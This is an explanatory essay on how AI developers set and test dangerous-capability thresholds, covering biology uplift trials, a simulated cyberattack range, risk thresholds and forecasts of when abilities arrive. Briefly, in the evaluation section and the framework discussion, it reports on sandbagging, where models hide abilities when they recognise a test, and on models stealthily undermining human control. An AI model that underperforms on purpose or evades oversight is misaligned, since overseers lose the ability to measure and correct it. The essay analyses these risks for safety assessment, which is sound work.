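One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, L/(G + L), applies if safeguards take the place of treatment. G is then the benefit of safeguards on a model with the ability, and L is the loss from safeguards on a model without it. If G is 99 times L, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of the ability is above 1%. If the model fails the easier-to-fail test in the first row, the developer is justified in leaving the safeguards off. The saturated test can no longer change the decision, because the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. The developer has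 to find a harder test or accept that it cannot rule the ability out.

The ratio of 99 is an assumption. Needless safeguards can block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and they use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 requires about 20% more computing power. A developer that considered the two kinds of mistake equally bad would wait to add safeguards until the model more likely than not had the ability.

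Failing a test is convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers drew out its full abilities. An attacker may put in more effort than they did and use better tools and instructions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* at one point found a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven of the 12 policies it compared. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the risks for which the company was still developing tests in 2025. If models became able to recognise a test and hide what they can do, failing even an easy test would no longer be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability.

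### What the frameworks count as dangerous

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover similar dangers but set different thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

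| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives meaningful help to people with basic training | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes production of a threat without people | CB-2: replaces the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | No separate level |
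| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. Critical: attacks well-protected targets with little or no human direction | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: works like a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: improves itself without people | Replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or helps to double the pace of AI progress | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or replaces any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost |

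Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on the resulting harm, so applying them requires judging how many people would misuse the model as well as what it can do. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is closer to a task description, which makes it easier to test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include cost in their thresholds for automated research. A system that could replace a research team at four times the team's cost might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

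Google DeepMind also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. Google DeepMind has added Tracked Capability Levels below its critical levels for significant but less severe risks. A model reaches one of these levels when it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, even if no test has shown that it can.

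Like a threshold of usefulness, each of these needs a fallback for comparison, in this case what an attacker could do without the model. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and for CB-2 Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. These comparisons stay the same when other companies release dangerous models. Another approach is to count only what a new model adds to those already available, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If each of eight successive models raises the existing risk by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the risk more than doubles overall.

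In practice, developers combine the two. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe to release, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and confirm that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

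### A High rating without proof

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Results on written tests gave reason to worry. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, scored 43.8%. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, so they come closer to the dangerous ability than textbook questions do. But each question's writer had already noticed the problem and described it clearly. A beginner has to notice and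 describe the problem without that help, then carry out the remedy by hand.

A better test is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

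The trial shows that expert-level answers did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have helped. Because so few participants succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which means the AI could have nearly tripled the completion rate or cut it by more than three quarters. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about four times as many people.

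In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, since someone who fails the whole sequence may still succeed at parts of it. But the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and choosing an analysis after seeing the data raises the risk of finding a pattern that is only chance.

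Even an exact figure of 1.4 would not have settled whether ChatGPT agent belonged at High, because OpenAI requires "meaningful" help but doesn't define it with a number. Someone picturing one student in a laboratory might dismiss a 40% increase, but would probably take it seriously if they considered every group in the world that might try.

Anthropic supported the trial hoping to resolve its uncertainty, but it still calls the results ambiguous. It also says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The trial is the best evidence on the models it tested, but it can't rule out a larger effect from the models that replaced them. A developer that needs an answer before a release has to rely on the quick tests, which its models already pass.

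### Three successes in ten attempts

In cybersecurity, testers can get closer to the dangerous activity because they can simulate a whole network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

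An agent that fails seven times in ten can still be useful to an attacker, though a business would hardly let it run unsupervised. A failed attempt usually costs the attacker only the price of running the model, and somebody else suffers the damage from a success. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give the attacker an 83% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also try many targets and doesn't need to succeed against any particular one.

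The increase from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of a large improvement. With ten attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, which overlap widely. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate on each step would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% to produce this increase.

On a real network, defenders might also notice a failed attack and shut the attacker out. AISI's range had no active defenders. If half of all failures ended the campaign, an attacker with a 30% chance per attempt would eventually succeed against a given target 46% of the time, even with no limit on attempts. At 3% per attempt, the figure would be less than 6%. Good detection raises the success rate an attacker needs, so completing the range doesn't show that a model could defeat a well-defended organisation.

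None of the developers' thresholds for cyberattacks states a success rate. A model that "can" do something might do it every time or once in 50 attempts, and if attempts are easy to repeat, once in 50 may be enough. A test with few attempts can easily miss an ability at that level. If a model's true success rate is 3%, there is a 74% chance that it will fail all of ten attempts. A tester would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Ten failures are therefore poor evidence that a system is safe, even though they are good evidence that it is unfit for ordinary work.

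### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It meets the second if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

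On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was continuing its evaluations before making a final determination. OpenAI tightened its controls immediately, isolating test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitoring the model's reasoning and actions for signs of danger.

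Responding early matters because safeguards can be required while a model is still being developed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A developer that waited until it was certain a model was Critical would already have been developing it without the safeguards its own rules require.

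By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. After gathering more evidence, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the ability to confirming it in 25 days, partly because testers can see whether software has broken into a system. No equally quick test exists for whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

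OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, but with restrictions. These included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the threshold that triggers safeguards from a second threshold for deciding whether a model with those safeguards is safe enough to train further or release. The second judgement can be harder because it also requires estimating how well the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

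OpenAI has since made that second judgement more formal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that models now need a safety review to move from each stage of development to the next, and that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Setting thresholds on risk instead

An ability matters in a safety framework only because of the harm it might lead to. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examine the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

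A risk threshold has the advantage of accounting for everything that affects the harm, including safeguards, the number of likely attackers and society's defences. A capability threshold leaves out most of these factors. Two models with the same ability fall on the same side of it, even if one is available to anybody and the other only to a few vetted researchers.

The estimate is the problem. The table uses the 1.4 from the biology trial, and the upper end of its interval, as if they applied to whole attacks. It shows the chance that at least one group succeeds, assuming each group that attempts an attack has a 0.1% chance of success without AI.

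| Groups that try | Without AI | If AI multiplies success by 1.4 | If AI multiplies success by 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 75.4% | 92.7% |

If the rule allows an increase of at most five percentage points, a model with a multiplier of 1.4 passes if 100 groups try, because the chance that at least one succeeds rises by less than four points. It fails if 1,000 groups try, because that chance rises by 12 points. A model with the higher multiplier fails in both cases. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and AI might increase the number by making the work seem feasible. The 0.1% chance that each group succeeds without AI is also invented. A developer could get the answer it wanted by adjusting these figures, which no test can check.

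The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and closer to the harm than the computing power used in training. Risk is hard to measure because AI developers lack the long records of failures that let aviation regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely connected with harm, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

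Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also consider regulators the most appropriate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Using risk thresholds this way would at least make a developer explain why it set its capability thresholds where it did. "Significantly help" could then mean "help enough to push risk above a stated level", under stated assumptions that outsiders could dispute.

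### Can developers decide too late?

When a threshold is defined with words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", the developer decides whether a model has reached it, and has a commercial reason to conclude that it is still some way off. The developer can also change the wording as its models approach the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its threshold for automated research in April and July. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

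A revision to a threshold can be reasonable and still invite suspicion, as Anthropic's research threshold shows. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a sign that the threshold has been reached, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The clarification fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering that condition.

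When a threshold depends on an effect, developers may also be unable to confirm that a model has crossed it until the effect has begun. Google DeepMind's level for accelerated research applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Anthropic allows for this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, but expectations are harder to verify. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold it used at the time, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

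The developers' best defence is that they have often acted before they were sure. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent and Astra, and Anthropic with its biology safeguards. Anthropic also committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the report would not depend on a disputed threshold. Vague wording can lead a developer to act earlier if the developer treats doubt as a reason for safeguards.

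However, Astra's case partly supports the critics, because safeguards that begin when a test raises doubt are late if the model already had the ability. On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that was not yet under the stricter controls. Some work had therefore been going on without those controls, when the company can't have known whether the model was already Critical.

Precaution also becomes harder to sustain as the safeguards grow more burdensome. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if competitors don't. It has committed to delaying a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Crossing a threshold now leads to an argument about whether the risk is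 acceptable, whereas earlier versions of the policy prescribed a list of controls.

Outside review could make that argument more credible. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the company's framework, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic requires external review of its risk reports in some circumstances, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

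OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common limits for the industry, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. To define the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. This would add a numerical measure to thresholds that are now defined with adjectives. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

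## Can a threshold tell us when a capability will matter?

Someone who knows what level of ability a job requires can try to estimate when AI systems will reach it. A company could use that estimate to decide how many people to train for the job, and a government could use it to decide how soon it needs new rules.

The method has four steps. The forecaster chooses an indicator that rises as systems improve, such as the time horizon, and estimates the level at which the capability becomes useful. This estimate is a range because users differ. The forecaster then extends the indicator's trend to that range and adds the time people will need to put the capability to use.

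If the horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it reaches a task of length T after

D × log₂(T/h)

months. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. An error of a factor of two in T or h therefore moves the date by one doubling time, while an error in D stretches or shrinks the whole wait in proportion.

### A month-long task

Suppose the threshold is a software task that would take a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. The task must be one connected piece of work, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A month is 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings.

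The estimated doubling time depends on how many years of data it covers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates are close to four months. The crossing comes after 15 months, in May 2027, if the doubling time is four months, and after 27 months, in May 2028, if it is seven.

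A user who needs 80% success has to wait longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes when METR evaluated it in March 2026. Reaching a one-month horizon from there would take 5.8 doublings, which is 23 months at the faster rate (February 2028) and 40 months at the slower one.

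The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 50% success and a four-month doubling time.

| Assumption | Months to the crossing |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 |
| Horizons double every seven months | 27 |
| The user needs 80% success | 23 |
| The true starting horizon is 30% shorter | 17 |
| The task takes a working week (40 hours) | 7 |
| The task takes a working year (2,000 hours) | 30 |
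| The work depends on reading a computer screen | 36–42 |

Changing the doubling time moves the date by 12 months and changing the required success rate moves it by eight months, but changing the kind of work moves it most. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. The last row assumes that horizons for visual computer use grow at the same rate as those for software tasks. A forecast based on software tasks could be two years too early for an office job that involves clicking through unfamiliar programs.

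Errors in measuring the starting point matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for uncertain task lengths might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would delay crossing the threshold by only five months.

A greater weakness is that the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for these models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the set's 228 tasks take eight hours or more. About nine-tenths of the doublings between 12 hours and a month lie above the 16-hour limit. METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing, but data from the early part of a curve can't show where it will level off, because small differences in the data would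 imply very different ceilings.

METR's November update provides a partial check on the doubling rate. The 50% horizon should have reached a 40-hour week in September 2026 if it doubles every four months, or should reach it in February 2027 if it doubles every seven. The update reported a horizon of one working week, which favours the faster rate, but it also included new tasks, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

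People who use similar assumptions can still reach different dates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive in February 2029, with a doubling time of 125 days. The doubling time is almost the same as in the example above, but the date is a year later because the commenter started from a trend line that ended with Claude Opus 4.6.

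### How Kokotajlo moved his threshold

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used this method to predict when AI will take over programming. Its milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

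Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, so at his new doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by just over six months, about a third of the total shift in his median.

He had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The best 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours. Reaching three years of work from there takes 12 doublings, so the faster rate brings the date forward by 18 months. Simple extrapolation with both changes gives the second half of 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The main reason is probably that progress in the group's model can speed up as AI takes over more of AI research.

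Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Nobody had measured what time horizon an automated coder needs. A forecaster who found the same model disappointing could have raised the requirement to nine years and made the forecast date later by as much as Kokotajlo made it earlier.

By August, the group had lost confidence in this threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The three now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift and U is the uplift of an automated coder, the wait is

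D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put an automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028.

Changing the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the wait. Changing the estimate of today's speedup matters far more. If AI now makes engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. With the new indicator, the main uncertainty therefore shifts from the threshold to the starting value. One input to that value is a survey of Anthropic's staff, who on average estimated their own speedup at fourfold. Such self-estimates can be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where developers believed they were faster when they were slower.

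Kokotajlo found it striking that his forecasts based on horizons, uplift and AI company revenue gave much the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. He chose them before working out the results, but the update acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Seeing an ability before it shows up in scores

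Forecasting is easier if the indicator starts to move before the ability is useful. Benchmark scores often don't, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 100 may both score zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep attempting a question until it had succeeded once or twice, then divided the number of successes by the number of attempts. By allowing up to about 100,000 attempts, they could measure success rates near one in 100,000.

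They expected the success rate to follow

p = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and c and α are constants that they fitted to the results of small models. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in size reduces the logarithm of the failure-prone model's success rate by the same proportion. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000, the power of ten has gone from −5 to −3. It should then go to −1.8, −1.08 and −0.65.

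| Relative size | Success rate | Likely score on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1 or 2 |
| 1,000 | 8% | About 8 |
| 10,000 | 22% | About 22 |

An ordinary test would show nothing for the first two models, but their success rates already imply the rest of the curve.

Hu and colleagues trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, and used the results of the smaller ones to predict those of the largest. On a set of programming problems, their best method predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the true figure was 5.990%. On a task of naming films from emoji, it predicted 0.31%, and the true figure was 0.26%.

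These were short extrapolations, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next. None of the true success rates was above 6%, so the experiment didn't test whether the formula still holds at the levels most users need. On five of eight further tasks, success rose faster with size than the formula allows. For such tasks, a forecast from early successes would give too late a date, which is the worse mistake if the ability is dangerous.

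The method also requires an automatic checker and questions that a model can't answer by guessing. It becomes expensive for long tasks. At a dollar per attempt, finding one success in 100,000 costs about $100,000 for a single question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, describes a cheaper alternative: looking for simpler tasks whose results correlate with the later ability.

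### How good have the forecasts been?

For agents, forecasters have mostly extended trends in the scores themselves. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings, plotted against release date, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In tests on past results, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of those tests looked only two months ahead.

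Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the best scores at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts for January 2026 from 421 people, who had answered a survey by AI Digest about a year earlier.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
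| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach that score around December 2026, but agents reached it about a year earlier. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, fairly reflected their uncertainty but was too wide for most people to plan around.

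Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. The top score was 97% by September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so the date was roughly right. For agents using the simple software they built themselves, they forecast January 2028, almost two years later. Because of the faulty problems and leaked answers that OpenAI had found in the benchmark by September, a good forecast of the score was no longer a good forecast of coding ability.

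Experts who rely on judgement have more often expected too little progress in AI than too much. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that across four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

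Later panels repeated the mistake. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct solutions. With so few problems, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%.

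In April and May 2026, a panel forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, when the best at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. This implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run rate rather than the recent one. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of the forecast. The median expert also expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is 1.4 doublings from Mythos and would take less than a year at either rate.

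Forecasts based on trends have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Careful judgements can also change quickly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later forecast faster progress, after several models had beaten the author's expectations.

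Forecasts of consequences have been less accurate than forecasts of scores. According to Epoch AI, respondents to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to High, and OpenAI did raise it. It first did so as a precaution, so a forecaster would have had to predict the company's caution as well as its models' capabilities. The survey's question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

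### After the threshold

Even if a forecast correctly predicts when AI will reach a score, any practical effect may come much later. Agents passed the human expert level on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but this did not mean they could take over most machine-learning research. In November 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of its researchers' own two-to-four-hour tasks. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are clean and give quick feedback, while real research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

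Other steps in the work can also limit a capability's effect. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other steps took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, unless design, review and testing also became faster.

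The same arithmetic applies to a whole job. If AI does a share f of a person's work, and the person can spend the freed time doing more of the rest, output per person is multiplied by 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the job AI does | Output per person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of tasks AI does from 80% to 90% doubles output, just as raising it from zero to 50% does. Most of the effect can therefore come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks.

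Gans (2026), in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks what happens to the people who do the tasks left after automation. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, a lawyer freed from reviewing documents spends the whole day on strategy and serves many more clients. If they don't, the firm needs fewer lawyers. The remaining tasks may also become more valuable, because people can give them more attention and because those tasks limit the quality of the whole service. These outcomes depend on demand, on how the tasks fit together and on how firms redesign the jobs, so knowing when 90% of legal work will be automated isn't enough to predict them.

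Gans also points out that adoption can happen in jumps, because automating one task changes how much a firm gains by automating another. Suppose a job consists of two half-hour tasks, and preparing the work for a system takes 35 minutes, whether the system does one task or both. Automating either task alone loses five minutes, while automating both saves 25. A firm would not use a system that can do only the first task, however well, but would hand over the whole job once the system can also do the second.

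Measures of adoption differ as much as measures of ability. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using it after about another four and a half years. Time horizons that double every four months would quadruple in the same eight months. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Spending suggests faster adoption. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release, according to the AI Futures Project.

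### Different users, different dates

Adoption would be gradual even if every firm acted on the day a system became worth using, because the day differs from one firm to the next. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, a user who needs a success rate of p crosses the threshold

4 × ln(p/(1 − p)) / 0.6

months after a user who needs 50%, if horizons double every four months and the slope doesn't change. The table applies this to the month-long task.

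| Success rate the user needs | Date of crossing |
|---|---|
| 20% | August 2026 |
| 50% | May 2027 |
| 80% | February 2028 |
| 90% | August 2028 |
| 95% | January 2029 |
| 99% | December 2029 |

The first and last users want the same systems to do the same work, but their dates are more than three years apart. The 99% date is the least certain. In MIT's projection for text-based tasks, the last few percentage points of success also take years.

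Users can also change when a capability becomes useful to them. A firm that builds a cheap way to check month-long projects might lower the success rate it needs from 80% to 50%. It could then start using AI for those projects nine months earlier, without waiting for a better model.

Which date matters depends on what the forecast is for. An economist who wants to know when AI will change employment should look at the users in the middle of the table, since a few early adopters hardly affect the national figures. For cyberattacks, the first row may be the relevant one, because attackers can tolerate many failures. In that case, a forecast based on when most businesses find a system reliable enough would warn people too late.
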